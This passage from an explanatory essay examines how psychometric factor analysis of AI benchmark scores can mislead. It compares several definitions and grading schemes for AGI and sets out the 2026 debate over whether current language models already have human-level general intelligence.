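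Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by calculating the correlations that remained after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer infers that improving one ability worsens another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If a pupil gets 70, 80 and 90 in three subjects, the marks are −10, 0 and +10 relative to the pupil's own average. These differences always add up to zero, so doing better than one's average in one subject means doing worse than it in another. With five tests that count about equally, as Krakauer's did, the remaining correlations will average around −0.25 even if improving one ability never worsens another.

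The few positive correlations are more informative because they go against this tendency. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This suggests smaller groups of related abilities beneath the general factor, though with only 19 models the exact grouping could easily change. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) similarly found one general factor plus smaller links between particular tests.

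### What uneven models show

Changing a model is a better way to look for separate abilities. If all its scores depend on one quantity, a change that lowers one score should lower the others too. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in carrying out requests, provides some evidence. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, the smallest version of GPT-3 scores −0.51 for language modelling and −0.57 for reasoning, where zero is the average model's score. An instruction-tuned version of the same size scores −4.00 for language modelling, but its reasoning score is almost unchanged at −0.54.

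Describing that result requires at least two quantities. However, these were small, early models, and instruction tuning is meant to move a model away from predicting ordinary text. Getting worse at that skill is less surprising than getting much worse at arithmetic but no worse at algebra would be.

More recent models are uneven too. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with rankings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other. This is compatible with a strong general factor, because if one component explains 75 per cent of the variation across many models, the other 25 per cent can still change the order of two models that are close together.

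Factor analysis misses whatever all subjects have in common, including weaknesses. If no model in a sample can remember today's conversation tomorrow, they all score zero on a test of that ability. Researchers might still find an almost perfect general factor in the remaining tests, even though every model lacks an ability that nearly every adult has.

### Definitions with lines and definitions with grades

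A general factor therefore can't show that a system has reached AGI in the usual sense. Ilić and Gignac point out that a general factor appears among people at every level of ability, and one could also appear among weak models. Definitions of AGI usually compare a single system with people, but they differ in the people, tasks and amount of time they specify.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI performance on five levels. An emerging system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A competent system matches or beats half of skilled adults, an expert one 90 per cent and a virtuoso 99 per cent, while a superhuman system beats everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one, which requires that performance on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence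 Requires* (2026), Morris and colleagues classed the leading language models of the time as emerging AGI and thought no system had reached competent AGI.

This scheme grades performance finely but has only two grades for breadth, and it doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose one system beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at 60 out of 100 tasks and fails the other 40, while another beats 60 per cent of those adults at all 100. If "most" means more than half, the first is a virtuoso AGI and the second is only competent, even though it can do every task. If "most" means 80 per cent, the first doesn't even count as competent AGI.

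In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade breadth more finely, using five grades of generality that run from systems built for a single kind of task to fully general ones. They rate a system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its surroundings separately, so a chess program can be highly autonomous and still have the lowest grade of generality. The grades make it easier to say that one system is more general than another without deciding whether either is AGI, but someone still has to choose where each grade begins.

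*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a threshold for AGI and measures how far a system is from it. In Krakauer's summary, an AI system qualifies if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues divide these abilities into ten domains, based on a leading theory of human abilities, and each domain contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. The domains include mathematics, visual processing, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for storing long-term memories.

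The equal weights are convenient but hard to justify. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term storage would score 90 per cent, yet it would not remember its colleagues from one day to the next. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, that system would get zero, as would GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ten separate scores are more informative than their sum or product.

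In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks like recognising objects, and a one-month AGI at tasks like running a large project. He extends the idea to groups, describing a superintelligence as roughly a system that could beat all of humanity working together for a year.

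These lines come in order because experts rarely do worse with more time. A system that beats them at a set of tasks when they have a day would also beat them when they have an hour. The definition thus replaces the question of whether AGI exists with a series of questions about how long people need to outperform the machine. METR's time horizon is similar, but it covers mainly software tasks and requires the model to succeed only half the time. Because t limits only the experts' time, a computer that took 34 years over each answer could qualify as a one-minute AGI, so anyone who cares about speed also has to limit the machine's time.

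People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. For example, an imaginary assistant outperforms most experts at 70 out of 100 mental tasks when they have an hour for each, but at only 30 when they have a week. If "most tasks" means more than half, it is a one-hour AGI but not a one-week AGI. Under *Levels of AGI*, it could count as at least competent if the tasks are an hour long. The assistant can pick up a new skill during a conversation but forgets it afterwards, so it can't score more than 90 per cent on the ten-domain test and is not AGI by that definition.

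### Has AI already crossed the line?

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have human-level general intelligence. They reason that people consider one another generally intelligent despite mistakes and weak subjects, and without examining each other's brains. They see no good reason to apply a stricter standard to a machine that shows comparable breadth and depth.

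A few weeks earlier, Hassabis had said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence. Both sides were discussing the same generation of models, but Hassabis's standard is nearly every cognitive task that humans can do, whereas the *Nature* essay compares machines with individual people, none of whom can do all of those tasks. A system could easily meet the essay's standard and fail Hassabis's. To that extent, the disagreement is about where to set the threshold.

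Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. One is whether a model's good results hold up when the questions change slightly. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered language models' scores. Bakshi describes a similar dispute over whether models can work out what people believe. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most tasks in one set of tests, but other researchers found that models did much worse on reworded problems. Those results come from older models, and anyone can settle the question for a newer one by rewording the tests and running them again. Researchers can also test whether a model keeps what it learns, or how well it handles a month of badly defined work.

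Other objections would remain after any such result. Chollet argued in 2019 that developers can give a system skill by training it on enough data, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence. Both sides can agree that language models learn from far more text than any person reads. They disagree about whether that should count against a system that already has the skill, which is the old dispute over efficiency.

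Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 requirements for general intelligence, and argues that progress on one can't make up for failure on another. Some of them are requirements for taking part in institutions, such as being able to take on obligations. A person could accept every result in the *Nature* essay and still reject its conclusion on these grounds. Bakshi attaches five testable predictions to the theory, but an experiment can't decide whether someone who can't enter a contract lacks general intelligence.

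In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra almost completed the ARC-AGI-3 games in one of its two set-ups, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. This is consistent with a criterion Chollet proposed in 2024, that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Passing one test can't satisfy that criterion, because someone may invent another that AI fails. The criterion also makes the threshold for AGI depend on the ingenuity of the people writing the tests, who could stop finding such tasks while some still existed.

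Background assumptions also affect how people interpret each new failure. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that researchers who think intelligence is a single capacity tend to treat failures as engineering problems that more data or computing will solve, while those who think it is many capacities see a fundamental mismatch between the system and the task. This part of the disagreement can become factual if both sides predict which failures the next model will overcome.

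Deutsch holds that where AGI begins is a fact rather than a choice, but that no test score shows whether a system is an AGI. He could consistently maintain that a model had made no progress towards AGI even if it met every performance-based definition described here.
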